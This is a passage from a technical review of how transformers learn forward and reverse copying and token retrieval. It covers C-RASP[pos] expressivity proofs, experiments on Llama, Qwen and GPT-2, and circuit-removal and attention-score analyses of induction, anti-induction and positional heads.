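To show that a task has a Limit Transformer, it is easier to write a program than to choose weights. Huang and colleagues therefore extended C-RASP, a variant of RASP by Andy Yang and David Chiang that is based on counting. They called the extended language C-RASP[periodic, local], which Veitsman and colleagues shortened to C-RASP[pos]. A program is a fixed list of statements that the language evaluates at every position $i$. Its main operation is a count:

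$$\#\,[\,j \le i,\ \psi(i,j)\,]\ P(j)$$

This counts the positions $j \le i$ where $P$ is true and the distance from $i$ satisfies $\psi$. The condition $\psi$ can only pick out distances within a fixed range, such as $j = i-1$. Programs may also add, subtract and compare counts, combine true-or-false statements, and test a position's remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as whether it is even or odd. They cannot test whether $j = i - N$ when $N$ changes with the input, which forward copying by position requires.

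Every C-RASP[pos] program has an equivalent Limit Transformer, so under idealised training, a transformer is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs on any task that has such a program. It is not known whether every Limit Transformer also has an equivalent program. The table lists proofs separately from experimental findings.

| Claim | Positional encoding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised training extends to longer inputs if a program exists | Learned absolute | Proved |
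| The same, for programs without any positional tests | None (NoPE) | Proved |
| Ordinary training extends on tasks with a program and fails on tasks without one | Learned absolute | Observed |
| Ordinary training follows the same pattern | Rotary (RoPE) | Observed, with an exception for unique-token copy |

### Three lines for retrieval

Unique retrieval is a single step of unique-token copy. The model reads K T B R, a separator and a query token that occurs once in the source, say T. It must return the token to the right of T, which is B, or the token to the left, which is K. The program for rightward retrieval has three lines, here in slightly simplified notation:

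```
PRED_a(i)    = some j <= i with j = i-1 has token a
BIGRAM_ab(i) = some j <= i has token b, and PRED_a(j) is true
NEXT_a(i)    = for some token s: position i has token s, and BIGRAM_sa(i) is true
```

The first line records each token's predecessor. At the position of B, `PRED_T` is true because T comes just before it. The previous-token head computes this line, which is the only one that uses position.

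The second line records which pairs have occurred anywhere so far. For this source, they are KT, TB and BR, plus pairs that include the separator. The program needs one such statement for every possible pair, so an alphabet of 100 tokens needs 10,000 statements.

The third line picks the successor. The query is T, and TB is the only pair that starts with T, so `NEXT_B` is true and the answer is B.

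For leftward retrieval, Veitsman and colleagues replaced `BIGRAM_sa` with `BIGRAM_as` in the last line. The program now looks for a pair that ends with T, finds KT and returns K. The separator also comes just before the query T, but it is not a possible answer. The two directions are equally easy here because the program stores pairs without their positions, and either member of a pair identifies the other when tokens are unique.

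### From retrieval to copying

Forward copy repeats the rightward step. After the model writes K, it uses the pair KT to write T, then TB to write B, and BR to write R. Veitsman and colleagues note that the program must also produce the first token at the separator and stop when the separator comes up a second time. C-RASP[pos] can express both additions.

Reverse copy repeats the leftward step, but the program must also ignore pairs formed after the separator. Otherwise, once the model has written R and B, the program marks both T and R as the next token, because TB in the source and RB in the model's own output both end with B. Huang and colleagues' account of forward copy already has each position record whether the separator has appeared, and the same record solves the problem for reverse copy. The language can therefore express both directions of unique-token copy.

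The theorem behind the guarantee concerns arbitrarily long inputs over one fixed alphabet, but a unique-token source cannot be longer than its alphabet. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to two broader tasks that include unique-token copy and have no length limit. In the first, the model predicts each token in proportion to how often it has followed the current token so far. Unique-token copy is the special case where every token has had only one successor. In the second, the model copies the same source repeatedly, so the output can be any length.

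They also proved that the retrieval program needs its positional test. With an alphabet of only A and B, a program for `NEXT_B` could be used to detect whether two Bs have ever occurred in a row, and an earlier result in logic shows that counting alone cannot detect this. The theory therefore does not guarantee that unique-token copy extends to longer inputs without a positional encoding, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues had shown that models without one can recover positions from the causal mask.

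### Why arbitrary strings do not fit

Huang and colleagues used an argument about communication to prove that no program exists for repeated-token copy. Alice knows the first $N$ tokens of an input, and Bob knows the last $N$. Bob wants to compute the states that a Limit Transformer would have at his positions. The heads at those positions read from Alice's half, but a message of $C \log N$ bits from her is enough, where $C$ depends on the model but not on $N$.

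The message can be this short because most of Alice's positions are indistinguishable to an attention head. Attention scores have fixed precision, so the states at her positions produce only a fixed number of distinguishable keys. Distance affects the scores only for her last few positions, which she can treat separately. She groups positions that would get the same score from any query, then sends the number of positions in each group and the sum of their values, each of which takes on the order of $\log N$ bits. She can do this for every layer because the causal mask keeps her states from depending on Bob's tokens.

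Suppose Alice holds a source of $N$ zeros and ones, and Bob holds a string that may be a copy of it. If the Limit Transformer can copy, Bob can run it over his string, and if it predicts every token correctly, the string is a copy. But there are $2^N$ possible sources and, for large $N$, far fewer possible messages from Alice to Bob. Two different sources must then share a message, and Bob would accept the same string as a copy of both.

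If $C = 20$ and logarithms are base 2, the message for a 1,000-bit source has about 200 bits, too few to identify the source. For a 100-bit source, it has about 133 bits, which is enough. The argument therefore rules out a single algorithm for all lengths but leaves open whether a particular model copies well at a particular length.

Veitsman and colleagues applied the same argument to reverse copy. Bob now checks a reversed string, but the number of possible sources is the same. The language therefore cannot express repeated-token copy in either direction. It cannot express binary addition either, because adding zero to a number copies it.

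Because the argument covers every Limit Transformer, it also limits what idealised training can achieve. Huang and colleagues proved that if test inputs can be arbitrarily longer than training inputs, then for some choice of training lengths the learner keeps failing, however long the inputs become. When test inputs are twice as long as training inputs, the theorem allows success, but only with models whose complexity keeps growing.

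The communication argument does not rule out unique-token copy, because Alice could send the successor of each token in the alphabet, a list that does not grow with $N$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves it unclear why repeats themselves cause trouble, and give a second argument that depends on repeats. Suppose a source contains a K, a long run of Ts and another K, with other Ks and Ts elsewhere. After copying the first K and some Ts, the model must output either K or another T. The correct choice depends on the exact length of the run, and no C-RASP[pos] program can determine it reliably for runs of every length.

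This second argument also fits Jelassi and colleagues' success with random letters. A C-RASP[pos] program can use any fixed number of preceding tokens, so it can match the last five letters. A five-letter sequence seldom recurs in a random string of letters, whereas a five-bit sequence often recurs in a string of bits.

### First and last occurrences

Some kinds of retrieval are still possible when tokens repeat. Veitsman and colleagues also studied queries that occur several times in the source, where the model must return a neighbor of either the first or the last occurrence. To find the first occurrence, a program can mark every position whose token has not appeared before, then use only the marked occurrence of the query. This method works for both the left and the right neighbor.

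The last occurrence is harder because the model cannot determine at a given position whether that token will appear again later. Veitsman and colleagues proved that no C-RASP[pos] program can perform this task in either direction. They reduced it to the simpler problem of determining whether A or B occurred more recently in a string padded with an irrelevant third symbol, which C-RASP[pos] cannot solve. This result is weaker than the one for copying because it covers only these programs, not all Limit Transformers. The communication argument would not strengthen this result, since Alice could send a short list of each token's latest successor.

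Sanford and colleagues showed that a two-layer transformer can return the token after the most recent earlier match. This does not contradict the result above, because their construction lets numerical precision grow with input length, while a Limit Transformer must work at every length with the same precision.

### Tests on small models

Huang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them at lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They gave each input a random starting position to train every position vector. They used 2,000 test examples for each range of lengths and counted an output as correct only if every token was right.

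Models with learned absolute positions extended unique-token copy to the longest range of input lengths, but models without a positional encoding did not. Repeated-token copy with a two-symbol alphabet did not extend either. These three results agree with the theory, as do the results on 17 simple formal languages, where the models extended on the 13 that have a program and failed on the other four.

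The researchers chose each model's size and learning rate by accuracy at lengths 51 to 100, and for most tasks they averaged only runs that had reached 100 percent accuracy at the training lengths. A typical training run may therefore do worse than the reported successes. The failures are more informative because they occurred even with settings chosen for accuracy on longer inputs.

Veitsman and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for all ten of their tasks, again training on inputs up to length 50 and testing on inputs up to length 150. They trained one set of models with learned absolute positions and another with RoPE, and averaged the results of three successful runs per task.

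| Task, in both directions | Program exists | Absolute positions | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a neighbor of a token that occurs once | Yes | Extends | Extends |
| Retrieve a neighbor of the first occurrence | Yes | Extends | Extends |
| Retrieve a neighbor of the last occurrence | No | Falls short | Falls short |
| Unique-token copy | Yes | Extends | Extends only as a chain of single retrievals |
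| Repeated-token copy | No | Falls short | Falls short |

The models for unique retrieval and unique-token copy had only two layers, as the two-head circuits require. With absolute positions, reverse copy extended to longer inputs as well as forward copy did, so these results don't suggest that transformers are inherently worse at copying in reverse.

When Veitsman and colleagues trained RoPE models directly on unique-token copy, the models did not extend perfectly to longer inputs. Models trained to retrieve a single neighbor did, so the researchers had those models produce a copy by retrieving one token after another. The plotted results for forward and reverse copy come from this chained retrieval. They show that a RoPE transformer can represent a solution that works on longer inputs, but training on copying did not find it reliably. The researchers left open whether RoPE is less suited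 to the task or the training was just harder to get right. The theorem does not settle this, because it covers only models with learned absolute positions or no positional encoding.

### Shared position numbers

A different approach is to change the position numbers that the model receives. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave the same number to tokens that correspond to each other. In a copy task, each source token shares its number with its place in the output. With 6 as the first number, the coupling looks like this:

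| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward copy** | K | T | B | R | = | K | T | B | R |
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **Reverse copy** | K | T | B | R | = | R | B | T | K |
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

In forward copy, the model has to read B, which has number 8 in the source, and predicts it from the written T, which has number 7. In reverse copy, it predicts the same B from the written R, which has number 9. The answer is one number higher in forward copy and one number lower in reverse copy, whatever the length of the source, so a positional head has to learn only one step in either direction.

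Cho and colleagues trained models on sources of 1 to 40 digits and tested them on up to 300. Any source longer than ten digits must contain repeats, and at length 300 each digit occurs about 30 times. During training, the position numbering started at a random value.

With coupled numbers, a model with one layer and four heads was almost perfect in both directions at all lengths, based on the median of four runs. The comparison models had either no positional encoding or ordinary consecutive numbers with a random start. They had six layers and eight heads because a single layer could not fit the training data, and they failed as soon as the sources were longer than those in training.

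Repeated-token copy has no C-RASP[pos] program, but the theory assumes consecutive position numbers, so this success does not contradict it. The models with consecutive numbers had more layers and heads, and random starts had trained their later position vectors too, but they lacked the link between each output position and its source token. Once the numbering supplies this link, a single attention layer can fetch the right token from hundreds of positions back, however often that token recurs.

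Position coupling moves the hard part of the task from the model to the program that prepares its input. This program needs the start and end of the source and whether the task is to copy or to reverse. For reverse copy, it must also calculate the position number of the first output token from the length of the source. The RASP program for reversal used a whole layer for this calculation. The largest position number used in training still limits the input length, which explains why the tests stopped at 300.

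Cho and colleagues tested coupling with RoPE on addition but not on copying. They rotated queries and keys according to the shared position numbers and varied the scale of the rotation during training. A 12-layer model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits generalized much better, up to 100 digits, than an ordinary RoPE model, which failed just beyond 40.

A general-purpose language model gets consecutive position numbers and may have to copy a passage from anywhere in its input, so the model itself has to compute which input position corresponds to each output position. The two-layer RoPE construction by Wen and colleagues does this only up to a limited length, which agrees with the communication argument.

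## Forward and reverse copying in pretrained models, 2025

Small transformers with learned position vectors trained only on copy tasks learn unique-token copy equally well in both directions. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, which often repeats a phrase but rarely repeats it backwards. Veitsman and colleagues tested whether this difference in training affects copying and found that pretrained models copy better forward than in reverse.

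### Prompting Llama and Qwen

Veitsman and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, all of which have openly available weights. They tested each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to follow requests. They used 1,500 test strings each for lengths 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with three random seeds. They stopped at 50 because letters and digits provide only 62 characters for source strings with no repeated tokens.

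The simplest prompt contained five solved examples, such as `r m a j s : r m a j s`, followed by the test string and a colon. A second version also stated the rule in one sentence, and a third gave it as a hint. All the examples used five-character sources, so a model that learned from them to "read five places back" would have failed on every test string.

Every model copied forward better than in reverse, at every length and with every prompt. The gap also appeared when the prompt contained no written rule, so a poor grasp of words like "reverse" cannot explain it. Larger models and instruction-tuned models reversed strings more accurately, but a pronounced gap remained in all of them. The prompt made little difference to copying, although written instructions helped the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

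Forward copying was near perfect even when tokens repeated, although no C-RASP[pos] program exists for that task. This does not contradict the theory, which is about arbitrarily long inputs, because these inputs of 50 tokens are far shorter than most pretraining texts. At this length, matching a short run of tokens is also enough to find the next one. For a string of 50 characters drawn at random from an alphabet of 62, a bound proved by Jelassi and colleagues puts the chance that any run of three characters occurs twice at about 1 percent at most. The same models made mistakes on longer and more repetitive text.

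The models showed the same preference when retrieving a single token. Across 20 versions of the prompt, they found the token to the right of a query token more reliably than the token to its left. They did poorly in both directions when the query token occurred several times, even when they had to use its first occurrence, a task that small models learn easily.

Copying was easier than retrieval for these models, even though a copy offers many more chances for a mistake. The prompt format may partly explain this. In the retrieval prompts, a colon separates the query from the answer, so the model predicts the answer from the colon. Before an induction head can search for the query, another head has to bring it to that position. In a copy, the induction head can search for the current token at every step except the first.

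### Reversing a list of commits

Veitsman and colleagues also built a more practical test with Git, a program that records a software project's history as a series of changes called commits. Each example listed 10, 15, 20 or 25 commits, newest first, each with a random seven-character code and a short message. The model had to write the list in the same order to undo the changes with `git revert`, or in reverse order to apply them to another version of the software with `git cherry-pick`.

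The Llama models reproduced the list almost perfectly in its original order but less accurately in reverse. The Qwen models scored at most 10 percent, even on lists of five commits, and Veitsman and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The practical evidence for the gap therefore comes from a single family of models.

The Git test also differs from reverse copy because it reverses only the order of the lines. Within each line, the model copies forward, as in the word-reversing task that Mehta and colleagues solved with hand-written weights. An anti-induction head would not be enough, because the token just before the finished line in the source is only a line break. To start the next line, the model has to jump back over a whole earlier line. The lower accuracy therefore shows that Llama has trouble with the reversed order, but weak anti-induction heads may not be the cause. A model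 that ignored the instruction and kept the original order would also have scored badly.

C-RASP[pos] does not predict the difference either. In an appendix, Veitsman and colleagues argue that the language cannot express word reversal in general, because when every word is a single token, the task becomes reverse copying with repeated tokens. (The corollary as worded says the opposite of what its proof shows, apparently by mistake.) But copying such lines forward is also a repeated-token task, so the theory puts both commands in the same class.

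### Fine-tuning GPT-2

If pretraining causes the gap, further training on reversal should be able to close it. Veitsman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 separately on each task. For copying, they made 15 passes over 50,000 training examples. The loss covered only the output, so the model was not trained to predict the random source.

Training examples had up to 100 characters, and test examples had 101 to 200. For copy tasks, these lengths include both source and output, so the longest training source had about 50 characters. As with the small models, the researchers shifted the position numbers of each example by a random amount. They counted only runs whose training loss reached zero. They took even one error on the longer inputs as a sign that the model had not learned a general solution.

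After fine-tuning, GPT-2 copied unique tokens perfectly in both directions at the longer lengths. With repeated tokens, accuracy fell at those lengths in both directions. Results on the retrieval tasks also matched the predictions of C-RASP[pos]. For example, the fine-tuned model could find the neighbor of a query's first occurrence, a task on which Llama and Qwen had done poorly when prompted. Their difficulty with this task therefore does not come from a general limit of transformers.

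The unique-token result may cover a shorter range than the test lengths suggest. The published examples of unique-token sources contain only letters and digits. If the full dataset did too, a source with no repeated characters could be at most 62 characters long, which is only slightly longer than the training sources.

The published examples of repeated sources contain only digits, so the alphabet also differs between the two tasks, as it did in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. With only ten digits, a model has to match more tokens to find its place. A model that always matched five digits would fail on at most 2.5 percent of random sources of length 50 and at most 10 percent at length 100, according to the bound from Jelassi and colleagues. Accuracy could therefore drop at longer lengths because the model matches slightly too few tokens, even if it has learned a general way to search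 by content.

Veitsman and colleagues measured the gap in Llama and Qwen by prompting, but did not fine-tune those models. Both use rotary encoding, and small models with rotary encoding that were trained directly on unique-token copy did not extend perfectly to longer inputs. Fine-tuning would probably also improve reversal in Llama and Qwen at ordinary lengths, but the GPT-2 results cannot show how far beyond those lengths the improvement would extend.

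### Removing one circuit at a time

To find out how the models copied, Veitsman and colleagues first compared attention scores in unique-token copy before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on forward copy raised induction scores, and fine-tuning on reverse copy raised anti-induction scores.

They then used path patching, which runs the model twice, to remove one circuit at a time on 100 random strings of lowercase letters. For pretrained models, the prompt also included ten solved examples, because nothing else in it specified the task.

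The first run is the same for both circuits. In every head, the researchers zero the value that each source position receives from the position just before it. In K T B R, position 3 then receives no information that T came before B, and position 4 receives none that B came before R. The researchers save the resulting keys and values, which lack this information.

In the second run, they insert either a saved key or a saved value, and only for the output position that would use it:

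| | Removing induction | Removing anti-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Forward copy, T written at position 7 | Reverse copy, R written at position 6 |
| Correct next token | B | B |
| Source position that the circuit reads | 3, which holds B | 4, which holds R |
| Part replaced with its saved version | Key | Value |
| Missing information | T came before this position | B came before this position |
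| Consequence for the head | It cannot find position 3 by searching for T | It finds R but does not get B |

The rest of the second run is unchanged, so in forward copy the value of B is still available at position 3.

| Circuit removed | Effect on forward copy | Effect on reverse copy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Severe in pretrained models, zero accuracy after fine-tuning | Negligible in pretrained models, none after fine-tuning |
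| Anti-induction | None | Severe in pretrained models, zero accuracy after fine-tuning |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention damages a different ability and spares the other. It is stronger evidence than a single failure because an intervention that damaged the whole model would hurt both tasks.

However, the unaffected tasks are a weaker check than they seem. In forward copy, an induction head pays little attention to the source token that matches the current one. Removing anti-induction changes the value at that token, so it would hardly affect forward copy even if the value were badly distorted. The same is true of the changed key in reverse copy. Setting a signal to zero can also produce internal states that never occur in normal use. Replacing the signal with one for a different letter would be a stricter test.

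The patching results also suggest that weak anti-induction is a more likely cause of the gap than interference from a strong induction circuit. Such interference could occur when a model has written R and B in a reverse copy of K T B R. The correct next token is T, but an induction head would attend to the token after B in the source and raise the probability of R. If this were a major cause of errors, removing the induction circuit should improve reversal, but in pretrained models it had a negligible effect.

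### Could the models have counted positions?

A model that located tokens by position should have still copied correctly after both removals. In forward copy, a positional head at position 7 must identify the key at position 3. GPT-2 adds the necessary position information before the first layer, and the patching leaves it in place. In reverse copy, a positional head at position 6 reads B directly from position 3, while the patching changes only what the head receives from position 4.

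The mixed route, which finds the matching token and then steps back one place, should also have kept working. The saved value at position 4 no longer contains the information about B, but it can still contain the position number, and a later head could subtract one from it. Accuracy fell to zero, so the fine-tuned models apparently had no working fallback of either kind.

The training procedure may have discouraged the models from falling back on position. With random shifts, the same source could start at any of almost 200 position numbers, and its length varied too. A fixed list of pairs, such as "from position 7, read position 3", would have failed on most training examples, while a content search is unaffected by such shifts. The zero accuracy therefore applies to models trained under these conditions, and GPT-2 might well learn to count positions if every source had the same length and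 starting point. Repeating the removal on a model fine-tuned that way would test this.

Random shifts do not rule out retrieval by distance, because moving a whole example leaves the distances within it unchanged. The length test provides separate evidence. A reverse copy of 50 characters needs distances of up to 99, and one of 60 needs up to 119. GPT-2 kept perfect accuracy on unique sources longer than those in training, which is easier to explain if it retrieved characters by content than if it used distances absent from training.

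Removing the relevant circuit severely impaired the pretrained models, but less than it impaired the fine-tuned ones. The pretrained models may therefore have other, weaker ways to retrieve tokens. These are unlikely to rely on fixed position pairs, because a given passage can appear anywhere in a pretraining input. A partial match on several tokens or some use of distance is more plausible, but the removal experiment does not identify the remaining methods.

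### What an anti-induction score counts

The patching shows that both circuits matter. The claim that pretrained models have fewer and weaker anti-induction heads relies on attention scores, which measure only where a head attends. A head can attend to the matching token without retrieving the token before it.

A head that only detects duplicates would get a high anti-induction score, although it does nothing to identify B. At the R in the output, it attends to the R in the source and passes on that this token has occurred before. The patching avoids this problem because it removes the information about the preceding token in all heads, whatever their scores.

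If duplicate detectors inflate the anti-induction scores, the scores understate the real imbalance in pretrained models, so this error could not have created the gap. But it could mislead researchers about where the anti-induction heads are. Veitsman and colleagues found them in earlier layers than the induction heads of the same models, and took the later position of induction heads to reflect their greater robustness. However, a head can detect a duplicate in the first layer because it only has to compare two tokens, whereas true anti-induction needs an earlier head to store the preceding token. Some of the early heads with high anti-induction scores might therefore be duplicate detectors. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure whether each head raises the probability of the preceding token when it attends to a match.

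A similar problem affects the comparison with retrieval heads, a category that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Veitsman and colleagues, Wu and colleagues looked for these heads by hiding a short passage in a long text and asking a question that the model could answer only by copying from that passage. A head's score is the share of copied tokens that it attended to most strongly while the model wrote them. For a ten-token passage, a head that attended most strongly to the right token seven times scores 0.7.

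Veitsman and colleagues describe retrieval heads as a broader category that includes induction and anti-induction heads, but leave the exact relation to future work. Taken literally, the definition of a retrieval head covers induction heads, which attend to the token the model is about to write, but not anti-induction heads. When the model is about to write B in a reverse copy, an anti-induction head attends to R, one place to the right of B. It would therefore score close to zero as a retrieval head, even if the reversal depended on it entirely. A search for retrieval heads during reversal would instead find positional heads and heads that complete the mixed route.

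### Does pretraining cause the gap?

Veitsman and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining. They argue that induction is more useful than anti-induction for predicting ordinary text, so training produces more and stronger induction circuits. Their results support this, since small models trained on each direction separately had no such gap, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on reversal largely removed it. However, they did not analyze the pretraining data, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

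Copying helps a model predict ordinary text. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular pretraining dataset, have already appeared within the same 4,000-token context. This figure includes every repeated "the" and does not show whether the repetition would help with forward or reverse copying. A more direct measurement would count how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as last time, and how often by the token that preceded it last time. The first count should be much larger, because names, quotations and set phrases recur in their original order.

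Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, observed a forward preference develop during training. They trained models with the GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium architectures (about 124 and 353 million parameters) on Wikipedia text, and the small one also on two samples of web pages. They then used a method from research on human memory. People who recall a word from a list tend to recall its neighbors next, and psychologists measure how this tendency depends on the distance, or lag, between the two words.

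Each model's prompt was a list of 500 common tokens in random order, followed by a repeat of the middle token. If the prompt were K T B R M B, R would be at lag +1 and T at lag −1. The prompt included no instruction to continue in either direction. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold.

Mistry and colleagues then disabled the approximately 5 percent of heads with the highest induction scores, and the preference for neighboring tokens disappeared. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on web pages. This links the forward preference in the output to induction heads in models trained only on ordinary text.

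The attention patterns were one-sided too. Induction heads attended most to the token right after the match (lag +1), and their attention declined gradually over the next few tokens. The researchers found no comparable decline on the other side of the match, whereas human recall favors neighbors in both directions. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers selected heads whose attention peaked at lag +1. That selection does not affect the output token probabilities.

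These measurements show that ordinary pretraining text is enough to produce a forward preference, and that this preference depends on the same kind of head as forward copying. They measure default behavior rather than the ability that reverse-copy tasks test, so a model that strongly prefers to continue forward could still reverse a list correctly when asked.

Sabry and Belz came closest to testing the cause directly with their snippet experiment, Bi-Induct. They trained one group of models on natural text alone, a second on natural text with forward snippets, a third on natural text with reversed snippets, and a fourth on natural text with both. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts on average, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

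The anti-induction scores stayed near zero despite the reversed snippets, which suggests that a lack of reversed text is not the whole explanation. In preliminary runs with the smallest model, the scores stayed near zero even when a reversed snippet preceded every text at the start.

The snippets did not improve the models' general abilities either. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were almost the same in all groups. On 19 simple tasks that a model has to infer from examples, such as capitalizing a word or naming the next item in a series, the largest model did best with natural text alone. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives the models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The lower two rows show how much the score on the 19 tasks fell when Sabry and Belz disabled the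 strongest induction head in each layer.

| | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity, with reversed snippets | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Fall in score, natural text only | 22.6% | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| Fall in score, with reversed snippets | 5.3% | 8.3% | 12.9% |

The models trained on natural text relied most on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that training with the snippets spread the same work over more heads, so disabling one per layer mattered less. Disabling random heads in the natural-text version of the smallest model raised its score by 17 percent, so the results for that model size are noisy.

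Differences in training may explain why fine-tuned GPT-2 developed strong anti-induction but the Bi-Induct models did not. GPT-2 trained only on reversal, and its loss covered only the reversed output. The Bi-Induct models had to learn reversal alongside ordinary language, and half of each snippet was random tokens that they could not predict. The number of examples is probably not the reason. The smallest Bi-Induct model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, in texts of at most 1,024 tokens, so on this schedule it would have seen roughly half a million reversed snippets or more. GPT-2 saw 750,000 reversals during fine-tuning, counting repeats.

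The schedule may also have worked against reversal, since the snippets had disappeared by the end of training and a circuit that helps only with reversed text could have weakened without it. Sabry and Belz examined only the final models, so they could not have seen a circuit that appeared and then faded. They also did not test reversal itself, so the low scores do not show that the models failed to learn it.

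Pretraining is still the best-supported explanation of the gap, since small models trained equally on both tasks do not have it and models trained only on ordinary text develop a forward preference. No pretraining experiment has yet kept reversed passages of varying lengths in the data until the end of training and then tested the finished models on reversal. A gap that shrank as the share of reversed passages grew would be direct evidence that the training text causes it.

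### Newer models

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are both from 2024, and there seems to be no published test of reverse copy on a pretrained model released in 2026. In 2026, Wen and colleagues tested frontier models on forward copying. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 architectures on 16 tasks, including forward and reverse copy with sources of 128 tokens. Its models are small and trained on the tasks themselves, so the benchmark can show which architectures learn to reverse but not how pretraining affects that ability.

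*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question in which the model sees a string of digits and has to pick the option that reverses it. One easy item uses the string 5, 1, 1, 8, 1, 1 and has four options. Only two of them have the 8 in the right place, and only one of those ends in 5, so a model can answer after checking two positions. A difficult item has a string of more than 200 digits, but the model still has to recognize a reversal rather than write one, so success would not show that it can retrieve every token in turn. *The Position Curse* (2026) is about locating the last few items in a list, which is only the first part of a reverse copy.

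The gap is therefore known only for older models, and it could be smaller or absent in current ones. Reversal improved with size and instruction tuning in the models that Veitsman and colleagues tested, and later models have had more of both. Newer models can also avoid reversing the sequence directly. A model that writes out its reasoning could number the items and then look up each number in descending order, so that each step is a search for a unique label. It could also write a program, as the instruction-tuned models in the 2025 study did for both copying and retrieval until the researchers told them never to generate code. A test of current models would need to rule out both methods or score them separately from direct reversal.

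## Measuring whether a head follows position or content, 2025 to 2026

Veitsman and colleagues identified the kind of retrieval by removing a circuit and checking which copies failed, a method that works only if the researcher already knows which circuit to remove. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores that can be computed for any head. To compute them, a researcher swaps parts of the input and measures whether the head's attention stays where it was or moves with the swapped parts.

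### The positional and symbolic scores

Let $L(x, j)$ be the score, before softmax, that a head predicting from a fixed position gives to state $x$ at position $j$. The head is purely positional on an input if $L(x, j)$ stays the same when another state from the input replaces $x$, and purely symbolic if it stays the same when $x$ moves to another position.

Trained heads rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. Suppose a head gives positions $i$ and $j$ the attention weights $a_i$ and $a_j$, and gives the same two positions $a'_i$ and $a'_j$ after their contents trade places. The scores for this swap are

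$$s_{\text{pos}} = \cos\big((a'_i, a'_j),\,(a_i, a_j)\big), \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \cos\big((a'_i, a'_j),\,(a_j, a_i)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two pairs of weights are in the same proportion, and lower if they are not. As an example, two heads read K T B R from the separator and put 85 percent of their attention on B and 5 percent on each other letter. A third head spreads its attention evenly. Swapping T and B gives K B T R:

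| Head | Weights before | Weights after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Symbolic | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping K and R would not distinguish the heads, because both tokens have an attention weight of 0.05 and every head in the table would score 1 on both measures. Three of the six possible swaps leave out B, so a plain average would give the positional head a symbolic score of 0.56. Urrutia and colleagues therefore count swaps more heavily when the two positions receive very different amounts of attention.

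The uniform head scores 1 on both measures because its attention has no peak that could stay or move. Urrutia and colleagues proved that only a uniform head can be both purely positional and purely symbolic. Replacing K at position 1 with B leaves a positional head's attention score unchanged, and then moving B to position 3 leaves a symbolic head's attention score unchanged. A head with both properties must therefore give K at position 1 and B at position 3 the same score, and the same argument works for any other pair. The theorem also covers heads that come close to both definitions. The variance of their scores is at most the average squared change from replacing a token plus the average squared change from moving one.

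### Scores in pretrained models

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The prompt contained 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. The swaps exchanged whole sentences. Heads tended to be positional in early layers and symbolic in late layers.

The balance also depended on where the answer was. Symbolic behavior predominated when the answer was in the first sentence, but positional behavior gradually took over as the answer moved towards the end. A score therefore describes what a head does on a particular input and may not apply to others.

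A head's behavior was closely related to how it used rotary encoding, which rotates different parts of each query and key at different speeds. The slow rotations behaved symbolically because they hardly change a score over short distances. Moderately fast rotations behaved positionally. The fastest ones often scored high on both measures, which means nearly uniform attention. Two small Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models gave similar results.

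Some retrieval tasks require a single head to use both content and position. Suppose a token occurs twice and the model must return what is paired with its last occurrence. A symbolic head cannot distinguish the two occurrences because their content is the same, and a positional head cannot find the token at all. Urrutia and colleagues built a head that adds two scores. One compares content without rotation, and the other uses a very slow rotation to favor later positions, enough to break a tie between two matches but too little to make a wrong token win. A copying model that has to prefer the most recent match would need a similar combination.

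### The number task and the letter task

In 2026, Urrutia and colleagues used the scores to follow heads through training. They trained a separate 12-layer transformer, with rotary encoding and one head per layer, on each of two tasks. Every input had 17 tokens: eight that included the answer, eight that could direct the search, and a last one where the search started.

In the number task, each number gives the distance of the next jump back. For K T B R 3 1, the model starts at the 1, jumps back one place to the 3, then three places to the answer, T. In the letter task, every token is a pair of characters, and the second letter of one pair matches the first letter of the next pair on the path. For K1 T2 B3 RT GR, the search goes from GR to RT and then to the answer, T2. Both tasks require one to four jumps.

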